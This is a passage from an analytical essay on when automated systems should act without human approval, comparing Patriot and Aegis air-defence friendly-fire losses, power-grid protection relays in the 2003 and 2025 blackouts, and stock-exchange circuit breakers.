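This case resembles saturation more than the others do. More automated checking of the data would probably have helped. The machine had the correct altitude, so an alert that the track was climbing, contrary to the crew's report, might have prevented the disaster. In the Dutch scheme, such an alert belongs to the consent level, where the officer still decides. There is little reason to think that automatic fire would have helped. The airliner was flying toward the ship and had not answered its warnings, so automatic fire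 under a doctrine statement that relied on those two facts could have destroyed it too.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the crews. Hawley, whose research group at the Army Research Laboratory studied the losses afterwards, traces them to the origin of the automatic mode.

Patriot's engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic fire made sense there because little else flew that high and missing a warhead would have been disastrous. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where tracks are harder to identify. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

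This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement and crews switched to automatic mode. Afterwards, the Army came to trust automatic mode and, according to Hawley, reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of this kind of automation. An Army investigator who read it after the 2003 losses told him he had predicted everything that happened.

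The Tornado was the first of the two aircraft lost. Patriot classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode but doesn't say so.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Before the second loss, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

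This safeguard failed because it was unclear where the authority lay. Someone who hears "ready" naturally expects another order, but here readiness was the last human step. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires displays that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such a display at headquarters might have saved the pilot. Semi-automatic mode would also have saved the pilot if the operators had questioned the false track before approving it.

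That proviso matters because the crews had learned to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also reviewed Patriot's performance and, Montgomery reports, found three contributing causes: poor performance of the system for recognising friendly aircraft, a failure to combine information into a shared picture of the air, and the way the Army had adapted Patriot's procedures and software for Iraq. The board noted that operators had been trained to trust the software, as they would have to in a heavy missile attack. An operator with the same training and the same wrong label on the screen might have approved the shot in semi-automatic mode.

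The board's figures also show why a low error rate per mission was not good enough. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in the first thirty days of the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The two friendly aircraft lost amount to roughly one per 20,000 missions, but Hawley counts them among only 11 engagements, so about 18 per cent of the engagements hit the wrong side. If an enemy had fired 200 missiles while friendly aircraft flew 2,000 missions, the same rate per mission would predict 0.1 friendly losses. The rate would not stay the same, because a massed attack makes the radar picture more confusing, but the mix of targets still matters as much as their number. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when nearly everything in the sky is hostile, and in Iraq in 2003 nearly everything was friendly.

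### Hawley's criticism of Patriot practice

After the losses, the general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at understanding an unfamiliar situation within seconds and overruling a machine they have watched work correctly all day. A trigger based on workload would have registered an idle crew for most of the day and a saturated one in the final minute, when it was too late to brief anyone.

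Hawley puts most of the blame on the Army. Training emphasised "rote drills" over problem solving, and crews moved to other jobs before they became expert. US policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience it could mean little more than having a person at the console. He writes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had not stopped the shot at the F/A-18. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what their training taught them.

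The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing, and began teaching crews to question how it had identified a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

Hawley had warned the Army beforehand, so he has some stake in this explanation, but the Defense Science Board's finding about trust supports it. His remedy is harder to assess, because he wants crews with much more expertise but doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this job would be. Better training would probably reduce mistakes, but it may never make a last-second human veto reliable. A designer should therefore not count the veto as a full safeguard when deciding what the machine may engage.

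Taking authority away from Patriot also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

### The USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships that day. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had mistaken the jet, which was serving as a refuelling tanker, for one of the cruise missiles. The pilot thought the cruiser's interceptor was chasing a drone until it turned toward the jet. The Navy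 reported no deaths or major injuries.

The Navy, quoted by Janes, listed three contributing causes: the Gettysburg and the rest of the carrier group had too few opportunities to train together, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the 152-page investigation described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Navy officials acknowledged the pressure of the deployment but called the shootdown preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

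These findings do not show which Aegis mode the ship was using. If the ship followed the practice Montgomery described in 2019, a person approved the shot, but a crew expecting cruise missiles has good reason to relax that practice. In either case, the aircraft had already been misidentified. An automatic mode would have fired on the same wrong identity, and a human check would have helped only if someone had better information and spoke up. The remedies that fit the findings are working equipment, a reliable shared picture of friendly aircraft, and training with the aircrews the ship is supposed to protect. Without these, changing the level of automation would probably have achieved little.

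### The case for automatic defence

Despite his criticism, Hawley supports automatic defence against large numbers of ballistic missiles. Operators who insisted on approving each engagement could fall behind, and those who distrusted the machine too much could hold it back when it needed to act. The time budget supports his view, because if ten missiles arrive together and the officer has time for five decisions, requiring approval for each shot leaves five missiles unanswered, however good the officer's judgement is.

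Montgomery goes further and argues that the Navy should stop treating human judgement as the safeguard against an unreliable machine, because faster missiles leave too little time for it. She is right about the time, but her example is a fictional destroyer. The actual losses in 2003 and 2024 involved friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles, an error that becomes more likely when a ship fires sooner. Her proposal therefore depends on better identification, and she says that crews must first be able to predict and understand what the machine will do.

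A reasonable compromise is to authorise automatic fire only against objects that are almost certainly missiles, only in sectors where no friendly aircraft should be, and only while an attack is likely. A sea-skimming object flying at three times the speed of sound meets the first condition. The crew can still decide whether to fire on a more ambiguous object, such as a refuelling jet returning to a carrier, because it is slower and leaves them more time. The authority to fire automatically should end if the crew loses contact with its own aircraft or the identification equipment fails, even during an attack.

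Crews also need to train on hard cases, Hawley argues, until they know when to trust the automatic mode and when to check it. Filipoff reports that in the ten years after the Navy introduced a new target capable of supersonic sea-skimming flight in 2005, it launched fewer than fifty such targets. Ships based on the US East Coast went almost 13 years without shooting down a supersonic target. Crews therefore had the least experience of how the automatic mode would handle supersonic sea-skimming missiles, which leave the least time for human approval.

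## Power grids: relays that act before operators can

When a large power plant fails, grid operators may have less than a second to respond, compared with the ten seconds the warship's officer needs to approve one shot. Engineers therefore leave the first response to protection relays. A relay can open a circuit breaker in less than a tenth of a second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

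Relays are deadline triggers that presume saturation from frequency, voltage or current.

### How fast the frequency falls

Alternating current runs at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, in North America and at 50 in Europe. Most large generators spin in step with it. When demand exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The swing equation gives the rate:

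df/dt = f₀ × (generation − demand) / 2H

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, and generation and demand are fractions of the generators' rated power. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply that rated power. If H is four seconds and generation falls 10 per cent short on a 60-hertz grid, the rate is

60 × (−0.10) / (2 × 4) = −0.75 hertz per second

Half a hertz is gone in 0.67 seconds. The fall slows later as other power plants raise their output, but that takes seconds.

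When supply falls short of demand, frequency drops faster in grids with less spinning machinery. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts the inertia constant of the Spanish and Portuguese system at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds at the time of its 2025 blackout. With that little inertia, a 10 per cent shortfall would lower the frequency by half a hertz in about half a second.

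In that time, an operator would have to notice an alarm, understand it, and choose which customers to disconnect. Even a rested operator with nothing else to do would be too slow, so measuring workload would not improve the trigger. Because the frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, a relay in one substation can detect a shortage hundreds of kilometres away without a communication link.

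### Load shedding, stage by stage

Under-frequency load shedding automatically disconnects blocks of customers to prevent what the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calls "a total collapse of the electric system". Engineers divide it into stages because cutting too much demand at once would push the frequency too high.

At the time of the February 2021 winter storm, relays on the grid run by ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, were set to disconnect 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz, another 10 per cent at 58.9 and another 10 per cent at 58.5. The table applies those settings to a sudden shortage of 20 per cent, assuming an inertia constant of four seconds, relays that act instantly, and no help from other power plants.

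| Time | Frequency | Total demand disconnected | Remaining shortage | Frequency then changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60.0 Hz | 0% | 20% | −1.50 Hz/s |
| 0.47 s | 59.3 Hz | 5% | 15% | −1.13 Hz/s |
| 0.82 s | 58.9 Hz | 15% | 5% | −0.38 Hz/s |
| 1.89 s | 58.5 Hz | 25% | None (5% surplus) | +0.38 Hz/s |

All three stages operate in under two seconds. Real relays and breakers take a little time to act, which matters when the frequency is falling fast. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the frequency in this example would fall past 58.9 Hz before the first stage had disconnected any customers, so the second stage would start even if the first would have been enough. A shortage well above 25 per cent would continue after all three stages had operated.

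In the 2021 storm, the shortage grew more slowly. Operators had time to order cuts by hand, and they kept the frequency just above 59.3 hertz. The relays remained a safety net, the role de Greef and Arciszewski intended for their range-based trigger.

Utilities choose in advance which circuits each relay will disconnect. The relay can't switch to different circuits if circumstances change, and it usually can't reconnect anyone, so customers stay disconnected after the frequency rises again, until operators restore them when there is enough generation. This prevents the repeated switching that hysteresis is meant to avoid.

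### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme carries out a prepared response to a specific event. Suppose two lines bring 2,000 megawatts from a group of power plants to a city, and each line can carry 1,400. If one line fails, the other will be overloaded by 600 megawatts. Engineers calculate this in advance and program the scheme to shut down 600 megawatts of generation at those plants as soon as either line fails. Plants elsewhere then make up the difference.

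Operators can often arm such a scheme when the lines are heavily loaded and disarm it otherwise. Like an Aegis doctrine statement, it lets people decide on the response while they have time to think. But it covers only the events its designers studied. If both lines fail, for example, shutting down 600 megawatts will not solve the problem.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC, writes the continent's grid reliability standards. It requires a regional coordinator to review each scheme before it enters service, and planners to evaluate it again at least every five years.

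| | Under-frequency load shedding | Remedial action scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Low frequency at the relay | A named event, such as the loss of a particular line |
| What it may do | Disconnect customers on preselected circuits | Carry out its prepared response, such as shutting down certain generators |
| What it may not do | Choose other customers | Devise a response to an unstudied event |
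| Who restores service | Usually the operators | Usually the operators |

### The failed alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began in the Ohio territory of FirstEnergy, a utility whose alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. The Task Force found that the software had stalled while processing one alarm and new data had piled up behind it. The main server failed at 14:41. The program then moved to the backup server, still stalled, and that server failed 13 minutes later.

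FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers. They restarted the main one at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. The operators did not realise for more than an hour that anything was wrong, and the system did not warn them that its alarms had stopped. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, FirstEnergy had no record of it. The operators discounted such warnings because they were relying on outdated information. From 15:05, three of the utility's major lines failed after touching untrimmed trees.

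A load trigger that counted alarms would have classified these operators as idle. They had about an hour between the first of those failures and the start of the fast cascade, probably enough time to act if they had known what was happening. The regional coordinator's problem was closer to saturation. Its software listed several hundred potential violations of operating limits at around 15:00. Its staff had to look alarms up, sometimes twice, to connect them with a particular line, and they missed some.

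### Relays that responded to heavy load as a fault

At 16:05:57, a relay tripped the Sammis-Star line, a main route for power into northern Ohio. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, but it had no fault. The relay could not distinguish these conditions from a short circuit somewhere beyond the line.

This type of relay divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so Z drops. The relay trips when Z falls within one of three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and has no delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and has a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond it and has a delay of one or two seconds, because it is a backup in case the equipment closer to a fault fails.

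A relay with a longer reach trips at higher impedances, including some that heavy load can produce without a fault. For example, a hypothetical 345-kilovolt line might be rated for 1,500 amps and have a zone 3 relay that trips below 90 ohms. For simplicity, this example ignores the phase angle between voltage and current, which real relays take into account.

| Condition | Voltage to ground | Current | Apparent impedance | Does the relay trip? |
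|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rated load | 199 kV | 1,500 A | 133 ohms | No |
| 50% overload, voltage 15% low | 169 kV | 2,250 A | 75 ohms | Yes |

Another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way over the next five minutes, each shifting its load onto the remaining lines. The relays all operated according to their settings. The Task Force concluded that the relays greatly expanded the blackout and sped it up, but did not cause it.

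An overloaded line can often stay in service for a while, until its wires heat up and sag enough to touch something. For the lines that the relays disconnected, that might have taken as long as 20 to 30 minutes. One smaller Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. If the relays had left the other lines in service as long, operators might have recognised the problem and disconnected some customers by hand, though operators who had missed the previous hour's events could have missed these too.

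By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down. Load shedding around Cleveland disconnected about 1,750 megawatts within seconds, which was too little to stop the frequency from falling. Load shedding worked better where there was more local generation, and most of New England kept its power.

Some relays also restored lines automatically, since most faults are brief. One Michigan line reconnected less than a second after it opened, while the grids at its two ends were 70 degrees out of phase. It then tripped again. Investigators found no evidence of damage to nearby generators, but suggested studying whether such lines need a check that both ends are in phase before they reconnect.

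### The relay-loading rule

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved a NERC rule on relay settings, PRC-023-1, more than six years after the blackout. The rule requires owners to set relays so that they still detect faults but do not trip on loads that operators could manage. Under one of its criteria, a relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the highest seasonal load that the line is rated to carry for about four hours, even if the voltage falls to 85 per cent of normal. In the example above, the owner would have to reduce the relay's reach from 90 ohms to less than 75.

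This rule takes the decision about overloads away from the relay and returns it to people, who usually have minutes to act. The relay still responds to short circuits, which can do damage in a fraction of a second. However, a relay with a shorter reach gives less backup against distant faults, so the owner may need other equipment to cover them.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the official investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two unaffected grids, found many interacting causes, most of them related to voltage.

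Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators followed a procedure that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed on in advance. They cut exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), switched 11 Spanish lines into service.

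The swings stopped, but these actions left lines more lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings. Voltages were still within the permitted range at 12:32. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence that followed:

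| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise as large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
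| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Many of the wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When they produced less, they absorbed less, which raised the voltage. Relays then disconnected plants to protect them from high voltage, and each disconnection reduced absorption further and raised the voltage at the remaining plants.

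Some relays acted too soon. The panel found plants with voltage limits set below the required level, and some that disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Other plants measured the voltage on their own side of a transformer, where it can differ from that of the main grid. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) puts the 400-kilovolt grid near Granada at 417.9 kilovolts just before the first trip, which was below Spain's limit of 435.

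Operators controlled the shunt reactors by hand, and about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Connecting the rest required time to decide and act, and the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and it did respond when the frequency fell. But disconnecting customers also tends to raise the voltage, and Albustami and Taha include this among the changes that raised it in the final minute. Modern load shedding can also remove generation that the grid needs, because a circuit that serves a neighbourhood may also carry power from its rooftop solar panels.

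More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with Europe, according to the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The swing equation helps explain why relays must act quickly when generation is short, but the first problem in Spain was voltage, which the equation does not describe.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its reactors had worked correctly and blamed power plants for failing to provide the voltage control that regulations required. The panel confirmed that several conventional plants fell short, but it also listed the manual operation of the reactors as a cause and recommended automating it.

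The panel wants a machine to control the equipment that people operated in Spain, because it had to respond within 38 seconds. After 2003, regulators took the opposite approach and restricted relays, because those in Ohio had acted within seconds on overloads that might have left people 20 minutes to respond. Both remedies follow from comparing the time available with the time a person needs.

Human operators restored the grid by restarting some power plants without outside electricity and bringing in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to rebuild regional grids failed, and Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4:00 the next morning.

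### Why engineers accept relays, and where the case for them fails

A relay can take only a narrow action, such as opening a breaker. It can't redesign the grid or change which customers get priority. A mistaken trip usually causes a local outage that people can repair, while a failure to trip can destroy equipment or black out a region. Engineers can therefore accept some unnecessary trips, provided that companies report relay misoperations and correct the settings.

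Relays are dependable when other systems fail because they rely on local measurements. FirstEnergy's relays kept working after its alarms had stopped. But a local relay can't account for the effects of its action elsewhere, or for hundreds of other relays about to do the same. The plants in Spain disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, which exposed their neighbours to it. Someone could also exploit these predictable responses by deliberately disturbing the grid.

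Engineers are supposed to prevent such chain reactions by studying protection systems in advance, but they often study each kind of protection separately. The Task Force found that relay settings for lines, generators and load shedding in the American northeast were not coordinated to limit a cascade, and were never intended to be. Testing each relay against its own specification would not have revealed this, or that Spain's load shedding was designed for a different emergency from the one that occurred.

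Albustami and Taha propose repeating the study as conditions change. Their software estimates whether the next event, including an operator's action, would push the voltage at any relay past its setting before slower controls could respond. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' response time. It needs accurate relay settings to do this well, so a grid company would have to collect and check them first. In Spain, many settings differed from what the rules required.

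## Stock markets: halting trade instead of handing it over

A stock exchange's circuit breaker triggers automatically at a preset threshold, as a relay does, but it usually takes authority away from machines. Trading programs react to one another's orders faster than people can follow. When prices move too far, the exchange stops trading. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2011), the halt is meant to let people "become aware of and respond to significant price movements". The notice describes it as a speed bump, which should not keep prices from settling at a lower level. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that brokers can use the time to reach clients and collect margin, the money that people who trade with borrowed funds must add when prices fall.

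Exchanges presume saturation from price, so a halt can stop people who understood the fall perfectly well.

South Korea's exchange has the clearest example of taking authority from programs. Its "sidecar" suspends program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once, but lets people keep trading. The table compares it with three American mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who can trade meanwhile | How long it lasts |
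|---|---|---|---|
| Korean sidecar | Index futures move 5% for at least a minute | Everyone except the programs | 5 minutes |
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Nobody | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% |
| US price bands | A share's price sticks at the edge of its band | Nobody, in that share | 5 minutes |
| New York's former replenishment points | A share moves past a limit set by that exchange | People in New York, and programs on other exchanges | Varied |

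The Seoul exchange activated a sidecar after a sharp fall on 23 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Sharp rises also trigger it, as on 10 November (The Korea Times, *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise*, 2026).

### The American rules

The market-wide halts compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its closing value the day before. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), from the New York Stock Exchange, sets out the rule. On 20 November 2026 the index started from about 7,176, which put the thresholds here:

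| Level | Fall | Index value that day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,674 | Halt of at least 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 6,243 | The same |
| 3 | 20% | 5,741 | Trading ends for the day |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, reports that a strategist told CNBC investors were "panic selling" that day. The index closed at 6,918, down 3.59 per cent, about halfway to the first threshold.

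Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. After a 7 per cent fall triggers a halt, the index has to be down 13 per cent before trading stops again, so the market cannot stop and restart repeatedly around 7 per cent. Trading restarts with an auction in each share, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. On the NYSE, a human market maker can run the auction by hand if conditions require it.

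A second rule, called limit up-limit down, sets a moving band around each share's reference price. That price is the mean price of trades over the previous five minutes, according to a regulatory notice on Justia (2024). For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5 per cent either side. If the reference price is $40, nobody may trade below $38 or above $42. If the price touches $38 and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes, according to TradingSim's *What is Limit Up*.

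The band moves with the price. If the five-minute mean falls to $39.20, which is 2 per cent below the old reference price, the new band runs from $37.24 to $41.16. A mean of $39.70 would not move the band, because under the LULD Plan the reference price changes only if the new one differs by at least 1 per cent.

These bands therefore respond mainly to speed. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute stays about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute mean, which keeps it inside the band even though it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour. A share that loses 3 per cent a minute would reach the edge of the band in about two minutes. This is sensible if the purpose is to give people time, since a slow fall already gives them time.

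*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, describes how the market-wide thresholds changed. After the crash of October 1987, exchanges agreed to halt trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, then about 12 per cent. Share prices rose, and by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5 per cent. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points, but that was still only 4.54 per cent when the index crossed it on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for 30 minutes and resumed, and the index then fell to the next threshold, at 7.18 per cent. The industry concluded that neither fall had justified a halt, and the exchanges switched to thresholds set in percentages.

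Any threshold set in fixed units can go out of date like this. For example, fifty waiting posts are a heavy backlog for five reviewers but a light one for twenty.

### Liquidity replenishment points and the flash crash

Before the price bands, the NYSE had its own way to slow trading in a single share. When the price moved past a preset limit, called a liquidity replenishment point, the exchange switched the share from automatic trading to an auction or manual trading, as WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* describes. This shifted authority from a machine to a person by giving a larger role to the exchange's specialists, by then renamed designated market makers. Each was responsible for particular shares and tried to find buyers when automatic trading produced none.

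On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes, in what is now known as the flash crash. The market-wide halt did not trigger because its first threshold was then a 10 per cent fall. That October, an SEC official said the replenishment points had intermittently stopped NYSE trading in a significant number of shares around the time of the crash. But the same shares also traded on other exchanges, where the programs carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports investigators' preliminary hypothesis that slowing trade on one exchange alone had made matters worse. Sell orders could bypass New York and go to markets with hardly any buyers.

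*“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011) gives times for three well-known companies:

| Share | Reached its NYSE point | Lowest trade | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 p.m. | 2:47:15 p.m. | $39.37 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 p.m. | 2:47:54 p.m. | $0.01 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 p.m. | 2:45:47 p.m. | $67.98 |

Somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent, 104 seconds after the NYSE had slowed trading in them to protect the price. Procter & Gamble also hit its low after the NYSE slowed trading in its shares. Both cases fit the hypothesis, but 3M reached its low almost five minutes before its slowdown, so the slowdown in 3M's own shares cannot explain that fall. The SEC and the futures regulator concluded in their final report, in September 2010, that many traders had withdrawn from the market.

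The same report describes a pause that seems to have worked. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. That contract traded only in Chicago, so sellers could not take their orders to another exchange. Five seconds is too short for anyone to phone a client, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by giving buyers' programs time to return, which is a different benefit from the one regulators usually claim for halts.

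Exchanges afterwards adopted circuit breakers for single shares, and the price bands replaced those in 2013, according to an NYSE fact sheet.

### August 2015: pauses that interfered with one another

The most severe test of the bands came on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. When some of the shares in the basket had not started trading or were paused, traders could not tell what the fund was worth, so they bid less for it or stopped bidding, and its price hit the limit of its own band.

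Each pause followed its rule, much as the relays in Ohio and Spain did, but together the pauses caused trouble. In 2011, regulators had already worried that pauses in single shares could interfere with the market-wide halt (questions reproduced in Justia, 2011). If many shares stopped trading, the index would still use their old prices, which could delay the halt. After August 2015, the company that calculates the S&P 500 began using prices from all exchanges.

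Many of the bands' pauses were also avoidable, because the exchanges had been measuring price moves from a poor starting point. A later amendment kept the same threshold but changed how the rule sets a share's first reference price when the share does not trade in the opening auction. In *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, Hughes found that pauses fell by more than 75 per cent, with an especially large drop in the first half hour of the day.

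### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and abandoned it after trading on 7 January. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
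| Index down 7%, market closes | About 1:34 p.m. | About 9:59 a.m. |

On the second of these days the market was open for less than 15 minutes. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

The breaker was probably not the only cause of the fall, since the Shanghai index lost another 5.3 per cent on 11 January, when no breaker was in force. But the pauses do not seem to have calmed traders. After the initial halt, trading lasted only seven minutes on the first day and two on the second.

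### March 2020

The current American thresholds first halted trading in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. They halted it four times in eight trading days.

| Date of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −8.01% |
| 12 March | −9.58% |
| 16 March | −12.18% |
| 18 March | −9.83% |

The halts worked well mechanically. Exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. About 5,000 options trades went through despite the halts, and the exchanges cancelled them.

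It is less clear whether the halts calmed trading. A study by the exchanges and their advisers concluded that they did, since prices moved less from second to second afterwards. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came at or near the opening, including one on 16 March that came a second after it, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also usually move most at the start of the day and then settle, with or without a halt. Certain shares became more volatile after some of the halts. The SEC accepted that the halts had not visibly harmed the market, and it made the rule permanent on that basis.

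### The halts of 2025 and 2026

American shares again came near the first threshold of 7 per cent in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. The S&P 500 fell 5.97 per cent on 4 April. When Asian markets reopened on 7 April, Japan's exchange briefly halted trading in Nikkei index futures and South Korea's used a sidecar.

South Korea then became the main place to watch circuit breakers at work. Its exchange halts all share trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, its main index, falls 8 per cent, and again at 15 per cent. At 20 per cent it closes for the day. Each 20-minute halt ends in a ten-minute auction at a single price, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The halt of 13 July 2026 was the seventh of the year and the thirteenth ever, according to NewsTomato's *코스피, 7000선 붕괴…서킷브레이커 발동* (2026). By 6 November the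 exchange had halted trading at least ten times that year, based on the count in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That day it stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after opening.

On 13 July the index was down 8.08 per cent when the halt began and 8.36 per cent about 25 minutes after normal trading resumed. Prices had barely moved, as one would hope, but this is a single day and the sellers may have stopped selling even without a halt. A circuit breaker that trips ten times in a year is no longer an emergency measure, and 8 per cent may now be too low a threshold for so volatile a market, as the American thresholds were in 1997.

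### The magnet effect

Some economists think a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt, which is known as the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt fear being stuck with their shares, so they sell early, and their selling pushes the price to the threshold.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gives the standard theoretical argument that a circuit breaker can increase volatility. Without a breaker, a fund that has to sell 10,000 shares today would sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon, to avoid driving the price down. If a halt might prevent the afternoon sale, the fund does better to sell everything now and accept a worse price. When many funds do this, prices become more volatile and a halt becomes more likely. The paper also considers a breaker that covers the main market but not a smaller one. As the threshold approaches, traders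 may move to the smaller market and make its prices more volatile. Investigators suspected in 2010 that the NYSE's replenishment points had a similar effect.

In Subrahmanyam's model, traders need to trade for reasons of their own. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), derive a magnet effect from disagreement and debt instead. Their model has two kinds of investor, optimists and pessimists. While the market is open, optimists borrow to buy more shares because they can sell quickly if the price drops. During a halt they could not sell, and the debt might ruin them, so they have to sell their extra shares by the time the halt begins. Only the pessimists can buy those shares, so the price at the halt is whatever the pessimists think they are worth.

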